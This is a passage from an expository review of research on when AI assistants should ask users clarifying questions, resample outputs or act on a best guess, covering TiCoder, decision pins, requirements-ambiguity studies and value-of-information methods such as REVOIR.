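Both kinds of test reduced mental load, but only the kind that users accept or reject clearly improved correctness. The differences in time could be due to chance. The 40% illustrates the problem of having too much to read. Given five similar programs, some participants ran only the ones that looked right, and others ran the programs but never found an input that exposed the bug.

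People also found it easier to discuss a concrete case. One task involved an "increasing contiguous subsequence", and participants without tests struggled even to ask what this meant. One managed it only by making up the list 1, 2, 4, 1 and asking whether the answer would be 1 × 2 × 4.

Another task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw a test giving 0 as the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] correctly accepted it, but when participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3. This suggests that recognizing a correct answer is easier than supplying one, although Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted a 3 if the tool had proposed it. Participants did not accept every test, though. In a different task, all of them rejected one that wrongly expected true for "Hello_world".

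A wrong answer removes every correct program, so the researchers consider it essential that users can skip a test they are unsure about.

The study measured only how well people check programs, not whether they get what they want. Participants received a full description of each task and could ask the interviewer to explain it. A user with a half-formed idea might accept and reject tests less reliably.

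Fakhoury and colleagues generated 100 programs and 50 tests per problem and used the benchmark's correct program to answer TiCoder's questions, so the results show how much TiCoder could gain from a user who never makes a mistake. The table gives the share of problems for which the top-ranked program was correct. The last column gives the share for which at least one of the 100 programs was correct, which is the upper limit for any ranking.

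| Model and problems | No questions | One accept or reject | Five accept or reject | Five with outputs | Any of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k, MBPP | 67.1% | 81.6% | 83.7% | 85.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4-32k, HumanEval | 60.7% | 76.1% | 79.5% | 82.5% | 89.0% |
| code-davinci-002, HumanEval | 30.5% | 51.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% | 91.5% |

A single answer produced most of the gain for GPT-4-32k, and five answers brought it close to the ceiling. The weaker code-davinci-002 needed more answers, probably because more of its programs had bugs. The paper reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points after five answers, but its results for individual models give an average of about 33.5.

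The choice of test also seems to matter. Putting all of a problem's own tests into the prompt raised GPT-4-32k to 80.9% on MBPP, slightly below what TiCoder achieved with one accepted or rejected test. TiCoder had an advantage in this comparison because it could choose among 100 programs and discard those that failed.

These results come from short exercises and models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models already do better on such problems, so they have less to gain. The method's main limitation applies to old and new models alike. If the samples all behave the same way, no test can tell them apart, and the user has nothing to choose between.

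### Decision pins

Mitsui tries to solve this by creating the disagreement deliberately. A model lists the points that the request leaves open, such as the negative radius in the sphere example. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs that are supposed to differ only on that point, and proposes an input that should make their results differ. The system runs both programs on this input and discards it if the results match. If they differ, a person sees the input and picks one of the two results. For a radius of −2, the choice is between an error and −33.51. Mitsui calls the record of the open point, the input and the chosen result a decision pin.

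CONTRA also writes programs both ways, but to decide whether a question is worth asking. Mitsui keeps the separating input so that the system can reuse the person's choice.

Running the two programs is necessary because models often propose inputs that don't distinguish them. In one case, it was unclear whether a function that finds the smallest number in a list may also reorder the list. A model proposed the input [3, 1, 2], but the function returns 1 either way, and the difference is visible only in the list afterwards.

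Mitsui tested the method on his 40 small tasks, using Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Each model found a separating input for 37 of the 40 open choices (92.5%). Without the step that runs the programs, one model would have found 31 and the other 36. Some of the inputs could not serve as pins. For one task, the two readings differed only in the kind of error they produced, which Mitsui did not count. For another, Claude Sonnet 5's input separated the two reference programs only because one of them had a bug. Excluding unusable inputs, Claude Sonnet 5 found pins for 34 tasks (85%) and GPT-5.5 for 36 (90%).

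By comparison, 42.7% of the 600 ordinary test sets for the same tasks missed the open choice. Naming that choice first and then checking the input is clearly better than relying on a test to cover it by chance.

However, the tasks favoured the method because Claude Sonnet 5 drafted them, so their open choices were ones that a model could notice. Only 37% to 40% of the points for which a model found a separating input concerned the choice that Mitsui had left open on purpose. A person would have to judge the others too, and some of them might not matter. No people took part, so the study did not measure how long the choices would take or how often people would regret them. Mitsui also did not compare pins with TiCoder.

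### Using a choice again

Once a person has chosen, the system can run the pin's input on a finished program to check that it follows the decision. Mitsui tried this on 703 programs that models had written without any instruction about the open choice. The pins and the benchmark's own test inputs classified 96% to 97% of the programs the same way. He read the 24 programs on which they disagreed and found that both methods had made mistakes. Four of these programs had no code for negative numbers and crashed on the pin's input. They passed because the pin required an error and the check couldn't distinguish an accidental crash from a deliberate one.

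The system can also put a pin before a later request as an instruction. All 210 programs that models wrote with these instructions gave the recorded result, but Mitsui tested them on the input named in the instruction. For a fairer test, he used different inputs and decided in advance that pins would have to beat a general written rule, such as "invalid input must raise an exception", with both models. Pins beat the rule by one task with one model and tied with the other. A written rule that stated which inputs it covered did as well as a pin.

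General rules failed when they left the model to decide what they covered. In one case, a recorded decision required a function for octagonal numbers to accept decimals, so that 3.5 would give 29.75. With that rule alone, both models wrote programs that did this. When the prompt also contained eleven other rules, including the one about invalid input, both models wrote programs that treated 3.5 as invalid and returned an error. Mitsui then showed each model the rules and asked it five times which ones conflicted with the rule about decimals. Neither model ever named the rule about invalid input, but running the programs on the pin's input revealed the problem immediately.

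Mitsui planned to test whether rerunning every pin after each new decision would catch such conflicts, but there were too few conflicts to do so. Adding unrelated rules spoiled 3 of 51 earlier decisions, adding rules designed to oppose those decisions also spoiled 3 of 51, and a third attempt spoiled none of 19. His tasks were separate functions that shared no code, so conflicts might be more common in a real project.

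### When the user already knows

A person who has already decided what they want may not need to see alternatives. Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems for tasks such as writing, coding and design, and distinguished three situations in which a request leaves something out.

| The user's position | What systems typically do |
|---|---|
| Would accept any reasonable choice | Fill in a default that the user can edit |
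| Has a specific answer but hasn't conveyed it | Propose an interpretation to confirm or correct |
| Has no answer yet, but would accept some options and reject others | Generate candidates |

Most systems showed the user something to react to in all three situations. Ram and colleagues call recognition a "universal fallback" and object that designers use it even when the user's intent is already well formed. They attribute this partly to how easily AI systems can generate candidates. But reading the candidates takes the user's time, and a manager who knows they want the fiscal quarter could say so.

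The review shows that the practice is common but not how much harm it does, because it classified how systems work and did not compare users who saw candidates with users who answered a question. It also covered only open-ended creative tasks, where users are probably undecided more often than when they ask for sales totals.

TiCoder's user study suggests that the objection applies more to complete results than to single cases. Its participants knew what the program was supposed to do, yet accepting or rejecting two tests still helped them. An input on which the candidate programs differ takes seconds to read, and it can reveal a detail that even a user with a clear goal hasn't considered.

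A fixed set of choices may also leave out the right answer. One system in the review writes four versions of a teaching dialogue and has the instructor pick one. Ram and colleagues note that this kind of selection gives the user no way to supply a missing answer. Mitsui found the same problem in one of his own tasks, where all ten programs from one model treated negative numbers in a way that matched neither of his two reference programs. A user who wanted that third treatment but saw only the reference programs' results would have had to pick a wrong one. The choice should therefore include "neither", with room for the user to give the result they expected.

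The options can also influence what the user wants. Ram and colleagues argue that people shown a different set of candidates would have formed a different intent. They cite earlier research in which people who used a system repeatedly came to believe that its suggestion had been their own idea. This influence may be harmless, or even the purpose, when someone is looking for inspiration, but it is a problem when the system treats the choice as evidence of what the user wanted before seeing the options.

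Almost none of the systems in the review distinguished a tentative preference from a firm decision. The distinction matters more if the system keeps the choice. Someone who picks an error instead of −33.51 without much thought has created a rule for later programs, and Mitsui has not worked out how to update a pin when a person changes their mind. Ram and colleagues suggest letting users mark a choice as provisional, so that the system could ask again before relying on it.

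## What it costs to ask

Every question takes the user's time, including a second one about a choice they marked as provisional. The user has to stop what they're doing, in many cases, to read the question, think and reply, and the assistant may have to wait. The reply may also be wrong, because people sometimes answer questions they don't know the answer to. Resampling avoids these drawbacks but has others. The table compares asking with resampling for the sales manager's request, using invented times.

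| Cost | In the sales example |
|---|---|
| Asking: reading and answering | Half a minute for "Calendar quarter or fiscal quarter?" |
| Asking: interruption | A few minutes to get back into a half-written email |
| Asking: waiting | An hour, if the manager is in a meeting |
| Asking: a wrong answer | "Calendar", from a manager who has forgotten that the board uses fiscal quarters |
| Resampling: computing | A few cents for twenty spreadsheets |
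| Resampling: checking | Twenty minutes, if the manager opens them all |
| Resampling: rework after a wrong guess | A morning of correcting charts and writing to the board |

Computing is the smallest of these costs when the task is short. Ten samples for one of Richter and Papadakis's short Python problems cost about 3.4 cents, which someone paid $60 an hour earns in two seconds. Checking takes far longer. In the TiCoder user study, programmers who had to compare five programs without tests spent five and a half minutes on each task.

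The effort spent on rework is harder to estimate because it depends on how often people misread a request and how much work they base on the mistake. Requirements engineers have tried to measure both.

### A failed project with unclear requirements

De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, studied a project that seemed likely to show how expensive ambiguity can be. A contractor was building a data-processing system for a fixed price. Work began in December 2007 with an estimate of 10,000 hours. It had taken over 40,000 by May 2009, when the project was cancelled after an independent test team reported more than 100 faults serious enough to block acceptance. The contractor blamed many of them on ambiguous requirements.

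The researchers gave 102 of the 279 requirements to three experienced engineers who knew nothing about the project. Each engineer wrote down the interpretation that seemed to fit best, and then they compared answers. They agreed on 36 requirements, had two interpretations of 41 and three of 25, so 66 of the 102 were ambiguous.

De Bruijn and Dekkers then investigated the causes of 40 blocking or urgent issues, including five that had seemed beforehand to be misunderstandings. They blamed ambiguity only if the software fitted one valid reading of the requirement, the testers had rejected it based on another, and clearer wording would have prevented the disagreement. They did not count cases in which the testers understood the requirement the same way but preferred a different design.

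| Cause | Issues |
|---|---|
| Wrong implementation | 27 |
| No matching requirement | 5 |
| Feature present, but the testers didn't know about it | 3 |
| Problem that nobody could reproduce | 3 |
| Request for a new feature | 1 |
| Ambiguity | 1 |

The one ambiguous requirement was that batch programs should finish "within a reasonable time frame". The contractor spent about 550 hours making them faster without ever learning what speed the customer would accept. That was about 2% of the 30,000-hour overrun.

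This result may mean that ambiguity matters less than engineers assume, because people who know the field usually arrive at the right reading. Or ambiguity may have mattered a great deal, but the contractor had already dealt with it. The contractor knew from the start that the requirements were unclear, held workshops about them with the customer, and wrote an elaborate design. The workshops took 180 hours, less than half a percent of the total. Preventing just one other misunderstanding as expensive as the one about speed would have covered their cost.

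The study can't separate these explanations, because there was no similar project without workshops to compare. De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that a visibly poor document prompts people to ask questions, and that ambiguity would do more harm in a document that looks good.

When the researchers rechecked 13 of the 27 wrong implementations, they found that nine had no matching requirement. The contractor had accepted these nine as bugs because the testers' complaints seemed reasonable. With the five issues already listed as having no matching requirement, at least 14 of the 40 concerned something the document left out. De Bruijn and Dekkers counted a requirement as ambiguous only if it had at least two valid interpretations, but missing information can also cause intent errors. Still, many of the nine were suggestions for improvement or comments on design, which the customer might not have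 thought of before seeing the software.

Clearer writing would have had drawbacks too. The researchers spent about half a day rewriting five ambiguous requirements. Four became clear to the reviewers, but nobody checked whether the new wording matched what the customer wanted. The researchers could have made the fifth clear only by dictating a particular solution, which would have ruled out others the customer was willing to accept.

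### Ambiguity in projects that succeeded

In *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected*, Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues (2013) found much the same in a successful project. Ribeiro (2016) summarises their results in *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*. The project had 205 requirements and continual testing. Ambiguity caused 3 of the 100 defects sampled, and all three took little effort to repair.

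Ribeiro objects that both studies examined random samples, which can easily miss a rare but very damaging misunderstanding. The numbers support her objection, since finding one case in a sample of 40, even a purely random one, is compatible with a true share of up to about 13%.

She therefore searched three complete specifications, 277 pages in all, for ambiguities that people tend to resolve without noticing, such as a misplaced "only" or a pronoun that could refer to two things. She found 18 and asked each project's chief requirements engineer about the ones most likely to have caused damage, four in total. None of the engineers had noticed them, but everyone on each team had read them the same way, and no harm had resulted. A later paper on these projects, *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications* (Ribeiro and Berry, 2020), concludes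 that a serious requirements process is enough to bring everyone to the same reading.

Four ambiguities from one company with careful habits are not much evidence. But the three investigations agree, and Berry, who co-wrote the handbook on avoiding ambiguity, also co-wrote two of the papers that found ambiguity did little damage.

The people in these projects discussed the requirements with each other, and in the failed project also with the customer. A coding agent that starts from one message has had no such discussion, and often won't begin one unless its prompt requires it. These projects are therefore not evidence that AI assistants can skip clarifying questions.

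*Detecting Terminological Ambiguity in User Stories* (Dalpiaz, van der Schalk and colleagues, 2019) offers evidence against trying to find every ambiguity. In the study, 57 people in 28 groups looked for pairs of terms, such as "car" and "vehicle", that might or might not mean the same thing. The search took a lot of time even with a tool, and it was hard to tell which pairs could cause trouble in the finished software. A language model can now search in seconds, but someone still has to decide which pairs matter.

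### Whether late corrections cost more

Ribeiro still recommends looking for hidden ambiguities early, at least in systems where a failure could kill people. She repeats a common claim that a defect found during testing costs at least 14 times as much to fix as one found during the requirements phase. Boehm made the idea famous in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) with a curve that shows the cost of a correction rising with each phase of a project.

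Menzies and colleagues dispute the general rule that issues take more effort to resolve later. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2017), they studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that issues developers resolved in later phases did not consistently take more effort than those they resolved soon after introducing them. They suggest that this "delayed issue effect" may occur only in certain kinds of projects. The prototyping experiment by Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt also gives some reason for doubt, because the teams that settled everything on paper first spent more hours in total.

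The evidence from the failed project is inconclusive. Its contractor spent 550 hours trying to speed up the batch programs, but might have needed many of those hours even if the customer had named a target on the first day.

The loss from correcting AI-generated work late probably depends on what has happened since the wrong guess. Regenerating a spreadsheet with the right months takes about as much work as generating it the first time, so almost nothing is lost if the assistant discovers the mistake before anyone uses the figures. If the board has already made a decision based on those figures, a new spreadsheet won't undo it.

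### Interviews, and when to stop

An assistant that asks questions should learn as much as it can in the time the user gives it. *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) reviews experiments that compared ways of getting information from people. Interviews were among the most effective, preferably structured ones, in which the interviewer plans the questions beforehand. Methods such as card sorting and thinking aloud tended to do worse.

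*Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Dieste, Lopez and Ramos, 2008) added 13 experiments and reached the same conclusion. It found no reliable difference in how long the main techniques took, although the evidence on session length conflicts. If that is right, interviews gather more information in roughly the same amount of the customer's time.

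The evidence is thin. In *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques*, Dieste and Juristo (2011) found 30 usable studies among 564 publications, and those 30 covered 43 techniques. Few researchers had repeated anyone else's experiment.

Planning the questions may matter more than experience in asking them. *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* (Aranda, Dieste and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Agarwal and Tanniru with 30 participants, in which novices who used structured interviews did better than experienced analysts who used unstructured ones. Aranda and colleagues then ran 12 studies in which 124 people interviewed a customer and wrote down what they had learned. Experience made no difference when the subject was unfamiliar. On familiar subjects, interviewing experience helped, but people with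 more years of work in industry did somewhat worse.

Another experiment they describe, by Hadar and colleagues, suggests a reason. Some analysts who knew the subject well left out obvious questions because they were overconfident or short of time. A language model trained on a lot of text about sales reports could also fail to ask what "last quarter" means.

Whoever asks the questions also has to decide when to stop. An analyst might stop at the end of a mental checklist, or when new answers no longer change their picture of the system. Pitts and Browne studied such stopping rules in an experiment with 54 professional analysts, who had 11 years of experience on average. Aranda and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the more experienced analysts did not gather more requirements, or broader or more detailed ones, so practice alone doesn't seem to teach people when they have asked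 enough. AI systems often avoid this decision by using a fixed limit, such as CONTRA's five questions, though training can also reduce the number of questions, as it did for CLARITI.

In industry, clarifying questions often take up several people's time at once. Palomares, Franch and colleagues (2021), in *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation*, interviewed 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish companies and found that meetings and workshops were the most popular elicitation techniques, except in small projects. The practitioners also named changing needs and priorities as one of their main difficulties, so a customer's correct answer can become wrong before the work is finished.

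A question can be worth asking even if some answers are wrong. If the sales manager names the wrong quarter one time in ten, the assistant still sends the right months 90% of the time, compared with 60% if it guesses. But the manager's reply removes the assistant's main reason to check, so the remaining mistakes may be harder to catch.

### Answers that arrive one at a time

A correct answer to a clarifying question can also be less useful because of how language models handle conversations. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared models given a complete instruction at once with models given the same information over several messages. All 15 models did worse when the information arrived in pieces, by 39% on average, according to the blog post *ICLR 2026 Outstanding Paper*.

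The models mostly became less consistent. Their aptitude, roughly how well they do on their best attempts, fell by about 15%, while their unreliability, the gap between their best and worst attempts, rose by 112%. Resampling might therefore recover part of the loss if a selector can pick out the good attempts.

Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. In early 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test with the latest models on six kinds of task, including code, databases and mathematics. The accuracy loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Models released since then may do better.

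A loss of this size could cancel most of the benefit of asking. Suppose the sales assistant is right 60% of the time when it guesses the months and would always be right if the original request named them. If getting the months in a second message instead lowered its success rate by a third, asking would raise the rate only from 60% to 67%.

One clarifying question probably does less harm than the setup in these tests, where the simulated user gave the instruction piece by piece and a model could start answering before it knew what the task required. A model that asks first and waits for the reply has no early answer to rely on. However, Laban suspects the losses would be larger with real users, who sometimes change their minds halfway through.

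To remedy this, Laban's team recommends having the model summarise all the requests so far and starting a new conversation with that summary. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) automates something similar by condensing the conversation in the background. Requirement refinement has the same advantage if the system generates the final result from the rewritten request alone. The sales assistant would start again with "send me the sales totals for February to April", which would take only one more call to the model.

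### One person and several agents

The burden of asking also depends on whether other agents are waiting for answers. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (October 2026) give the example of two coding agents that work for the same person and have both stopped to wait for an answer. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building an online checkout and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

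Some organisations already manage this kind of competition for attention. Wang and colleagues mention that when staff are in short supply, OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can adjust the point at which its customer-service agents pass a case to a person. Anthropic employees have built tools to sort through their agents' requests.

In the paper's mathematical model, each agent lacks one piece of information and may have other work that doesn't depend on it. In each short time period, an agent can search old records for the information, do some of its other work, or wait. It can also send the person a question. In each period, the person is available with probability a and answers at most one question. An agent can keep searching after it has asked, and withdraws its question if it finds the answer.

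There are four costs, and the aim is to keep their expected total as low as possible:

- w for every period in which a task is unfinished
- c for every search
- κ for every question sent, which represents the interruption
- η for every answer, which represents the person's time

Suppose the records contain the information with probability p and, if they do, each search finds it with probability α. Each failed search makes it less likely that the information is there at all. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

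q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the chance is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 4% for the fifth.

An agent that has asked its question and has no other work should keep searching while the person is away, as long as

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

A successful search saves the time the person would spend answering and an average wait of 1/a periods. The left side is that saving multiplied by the chance that the search succeeds. With w and η at 1, a at 0.5 and c at 0.1, searching is worthwhile until five attempts have failed.

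The interruption cost κ affects when the agent should ask. In the same example, the agent should ask at once if κ is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if κ is 8, and after six if κ is 60.

An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one. The idle agent would waste time waiting for a reply, so it may as well search first. The busy agent would have to put off useful work to search, but it can continue that work while it waits. In one of the paper's examples, adding one unit of other work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw their questions can also mean that the person answers more of them. In another example, it does this while lowering the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. A system that asks less often is therefore not necessarily using the person's attention better.

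With several agents, the best question to answer next depends on all the others. In the paper's example, task A is urgent, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer by searching. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. But if there is also a third task that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the person free for the third task. No ranking that scores each task separately can get both cases right.

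Wang and colleagues estimate the cost of sharing a person by looking at two tasks at a time. If neither agent can find its answer by searching and neither has other work, sharing costs

min(w1, w2) / a,

because the less urgent task has to wait longer. If the person is available half the time and the tasks have delay costs of 4 and 1 per period, the less urgent one waits two extra periods on average, at a cost of 2.

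In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a policy that takes these pairwise costs into account came, on average, within 0.07% of the lowest possible total cost. Its total was 18% lower than that of always asking, and 29% lower than that of finishing the other work, searching once and then asking. It was only 1.1% lower than that of a policy that weighed each task's costs carefully but ignored the other agents. In larger simulations, this last difference grew to 12.1% with 48 tasks, so the queue matters much more when someone supervises dozens of agents than when they supervise three.

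Wang and colleagues also tried the policy with real language-model agents, which had to choose suppliers without knowing the latest acceptable delivery time. A script simulated the person. With four agents, expensive searches and a person available a quarter of the time, the policy cost 11.2% less than the one that ignored the other agents, though the saving varied widely across the ten trials. When searches were expensive but the person was always available, the two policies cost the same.

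The researchers themselves set the costs of interrupting and answering, and their script didn't account for people getting tired of questions. Real people also tend to answer several questions in one sitting, which the model doesn't allow. For anyone choosing between asking and resampling, the most important limitation is that the model's agents never act on a guess. They either find the missing information or wait for it, so the model accounts for delay but not for work redone after a wrong guess.

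## Deciding whether to ask, act or sample more

An assistant should ask a question when the expected improvement in the result, called the value of information, outweighs the drawbacks of asking, and otherwise act on its best guess. The drawbacks are the reading, interruption, waiting and mistaken replies that come with any question. Decision theorists worked out this rule in the 1960s, and *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents built on language models.

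### What an answer is worth

Let b(θ) be the probability the assistant gives to each possible intent θ, and U(θ, a) the usefulness of action a to a user with that intent. If the assistant acts now, it picks the action with the best average result, which is worth

V(b) = max over a of [sum over θ of b(θ) × U(θ, a)].

If it first asks question q and hears answer y, its probabilities change to b_y, and it picks the best action for those instead. The value of information is the average improvement:

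VoI(q) = [sum over y of P(y) × V(b_y)] − V(b).

The assistant subtracts a penalty c from each question's value of information, VoI(q). It asks the question with the highest result if that result is above zero, and otherwise it acts.

Suppose a wrong sales total wastes L minutes of the manager's time and a right one wastes none. The assistant's best guess, the calendar quarter, is wrong four times in ten, so acting on it wastes 0.4L minutes on average. The table compares the questions from the earlier example, assuming the manager answers correctly.

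| Question | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this for a meeting?" | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| "Do you mean the last three full months?" | 0.47 bits | 0.1L |
| "Do you mean the fiscal quarter?" | 0.88 bits | 0.3L |
| "Do you mean the calendar quarter?" | 0.97 bits | 0.3L |
| "Which of the three do you mean?" | 1.30 bits | 0.4L |

The calendar question gives more information than the fiscal one but is worth the same, because after either, the assistant is wrong only for the one manager in ten who wanted the last three full months.

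A fact can affect the outcome without being worth asking about. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks in which an operator knows facts missing from the agent's records, and used a solver to compute what each missing fact was worth. In a task about blending ingredients for candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit but doesn't change the best blend, so an agent that knows everything else gains nothing by asking about it. Asking about the price of maltose can help, because the true price changes the best blend.

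Models are poor at distinguishing facts that change the best plan from facts that don't. Tang and colleagues tested four models on pairs of similar-sounding facts, only one of which affected the best plan. The irrelevant fact might be, for example, the time by which a different vehicle must be back at the depot. Before submitting a first plan, three of the models learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the irrelevant ones. The fourth model hardly asked anything.

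Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that, with correct probabilities, the value of information is never negative. This is because an assistant can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. Asking a question can therefore be a mistake only if the answer isn't worth the trouble of getting it, or if the assistant's probabilities are wrong.

### The sales example in minutes

Suppose answering "Which of the three do you mean?" takes two minutes of the manager's time, including the interruption. Suppose also that one time in twenty the manager answers wrongly and the assistant uses the wrong months. The expected loss from asking is then 2 + 0.05L minutes.

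The assistant could instead generate twenty ordinary samples, group those with the same total, and show the manager one from each group. Suppose looking at them takes 1.5 minutes. A manager who picks among twenty samples succeeds about 0.79 of the time, because the right total is missing with probability 0.208. The expected loss from showing the groups is therefore 1.5 + 0.208L minutes. The assistant could also deliberately write one spreadsheet for each of the three readings. If the manager picks the wrong one as often as they would answer a question wrongly, the expected loss is 1.5 + 0.05L minutes.

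| Option | Average cost in minutes | L = 1 | L = 10 | L = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the calendar quarter | 0.4L | 0.4 | 4 | 24 |
| Ask which months | 2 + 0.05L | 2.05 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Show the groups found in twenty samples | 1.5 + 0.208L | 1.7 | 3.6 | 14 |
| Show one result for each reading | 1.5 + 0.05L | 1.55 | 2 | 4.5 |

Asking beats acting when a mistake would lose the manager more than 5.7 minutes. If it would lose only a minute, the assistant should just send the calendar quarter. Showing the groups from ordinary samples is never the best of the three options, because it beats acting only when a mistake would lose more than 7.8 minutes and beats asking only when it would lose less than 3.2.

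Acting does badly at L = 60 because the most likely reading has a probability of only 0.6. The break-even point of 5.7 minutes depends mainly on the assumption that asking takes two minutes. If the question broke the manager's concentration and took ten minutes, the break-even point would rise to about 29 minutes. The figures also leave out the wait for an answer, which matters if the manager is in a meeting and the totals are urgent.

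The ordinary samples do badly because they rarely or never cover two of the three readings. The 0.208 is generous because it leaves out the chance that a manager sees the right total but picks another. With the same one-in-twenty error as the other options, the expected time lost by showing the groups would be about 16 minutes at L = 60. But the 0.208 also counts every manager who doesn't see the right total as ending up with a wrong one. If the manager noticed, chose "none of these" and spent two more minutes naming the months, the expected time lost would fall to about 1.9 + 0.05L, slightly less than for asking.

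Showing all three readings takes 1.5 minutes and asking takes 2, so the half-minute advantage depends entirely on how quickly the manager can recognise the right total. The assistant also has to think of all three readings, and if it can, it could list them in its question too.

All these figures assume that the arithmetic is right. Suppose instead that one sample in five makes the refund mistake, which a vote removes. With L = 60, the average costs are:

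| | One sample | Vote among twenty samples |
|---|---|---|
| Without asking | 32 minutes | 24 minutes |
| After asking which months | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |

The assistant should use both the question and the vote, since the vote takes none of the manager's time. If the manager had written "last fiscal quarter", a single sample would waste 12 minutes on average, a vote would save nearly all of that time, and a question about the months would not help.

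### How REVOIR estimates the two values

The sales example assumes known probabilities, but a real assistant has to estimate them. In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues introduced a method for this called REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning). They tried it on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions. The method has seven steps.

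1. A language model lists five different guesses at what the user means.
2. The model scores each guess from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The system scales the scores to add up to 1 and uses them as probabilities.
3. The model writes an answer to the request and scores it against each guess. The weighted average of these scores, between 0 and 1, is the value of acting.
4. The model writes five candidate questions.
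5. For each question, the model plays the user once for every guess and replies as someone with that intent would. After each simulated reply, it revises the probabilities, writes a new answer and scores that.
6. The average of the new scores, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is the value of asking that question. The system keeps the question with the highest value.
7. If asking is worth more than acting, the system puts the question to the user, adds the reply to the conversation and returns to step 1. Otherwise it sends the answer from step 3.

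Resampling fits into step 3, where the model can write several answers and keep the one with the best average score. This raises the value of acting, so the model is less likely to ask a question. In this experiment, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues generated only one answer at a time to save computing. More answers would help most when some are simply better than others, or when one covers several readings, for example by naming the actor in each version of the film.

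REVOIR penalizes messages by word count. The penalty is zero up to a limit, such as 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, then rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit. A ten-word question with a short reply therefore carries no penalty, and REVOIR will ask it if the model predicts even a slight improvement. A cap on the number of questions prevents endless conversations, but there is no penalty for the interruption itself. Protecting a busy manager's attention would require a fixed penalty for each question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used one in a second experiment, on household tasks, but set it at only 0.0005 on a scale where a perfect result scores 1.

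### When the user can correct the result

Sending a result can also produce information, because a user who gets the wrong one may say so. REVOIR takes this into account by adding a term to the value of acting:

value of acting = value of the first answer + P(correction) × (value of the revised answer − cost of the correction).

The model estimates the probability of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight among its guesses, which would be 0.4 for the sales request. To estimate the revised answer's value, it simulates a correction for each guess and writes a new answer based on that correction, much as it does for a question.

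In the sales example, suppose a correction takes the manager three minutes, and let s be the chance that they notice a wrong total before using it. A wrong total then wastes 3s + L(1 − s) minutes on average instead of L. Asking still beats acting when this average is above 5.7 minutes. With L = 60, acting first is better only if the manager would catch more than 95% of wrong totals. They might catch that many if they open the file and look at the dates, but not if they forward it straight to the board.

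Experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest that corrections are also less informative than a simulation implies. In 79 sessions, 19 people played the operator who knew the missing facts. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. If someone replies only "that's wrong", the assistant can rule out one reading but may need another round to find the right one. Participants had instructions to answer only questions about specific objects, so they may have volunteered less than a manager who wants the work done.

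REVOIR also uses the same probability of a correction for every answer, even though an answer that covers every reading is less likely to need correcting than one that assumes a single reading.

### Where the estimates can fail

REVOIR estimates the value of asking the user one question and then acting, so it can undervalue a question whose answer matters only in combination with others. In one of the planning tasks by Tang and colleagues, an agent schedules door-to-door rides for two vehicles, and the records omit a rule that no ride may last more than 25 minutes. When the agent has only the records, learning this rule is worth nothing, because the same plan is best with or without it. Once the agent has the other missing facts, lacking the rule can reduce the plan's quality by 14%. The pattern is reversed for the deadline for one vehicle's return. Lacking the deadline can reduce quality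 by 35% when the agent has only the records, but by less than 1% once it has the other missing facts.

Planning further ahead is feasible in small, well-defined problems. Wang and colleagues do it for a single agent, but the number of situations to consider grows exponentially with the number of agents. An open conversation has far more possible turns than their model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name the one-step view as a limitation and also note that REVOIR isn't designed to mix questions freely with actions that only partly complete a task.

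More seriously, the calculation depends on the model's own probabilities. Suppose the assistant took them from its samples, 95% of which use the calendar quarter. It would estimate the expected loss from acting at 0.05L, which is always less than the 2 + 0.05L for asking, so it would never ask. At L = 60, it would expect to lose three minutes by acting, while the true average was 24. Listing several guesses and scoring them, as REVOIR does, may give better probabilities than counting samples, but a reading the model never lists cannot affect the decision.

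Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method with simulated users, and had nine people check part of the simulation by reading conversations and judging whether the last answer would have satisfied them. These people agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. Most of the disagreements were over answers the simulated user had rejected, 10 of 18 of which people would have accepted. Real users might therefore send fewer corrections than the simulated ones did, sometimes because they accept an answer that doesn't match what they were supposed to want.

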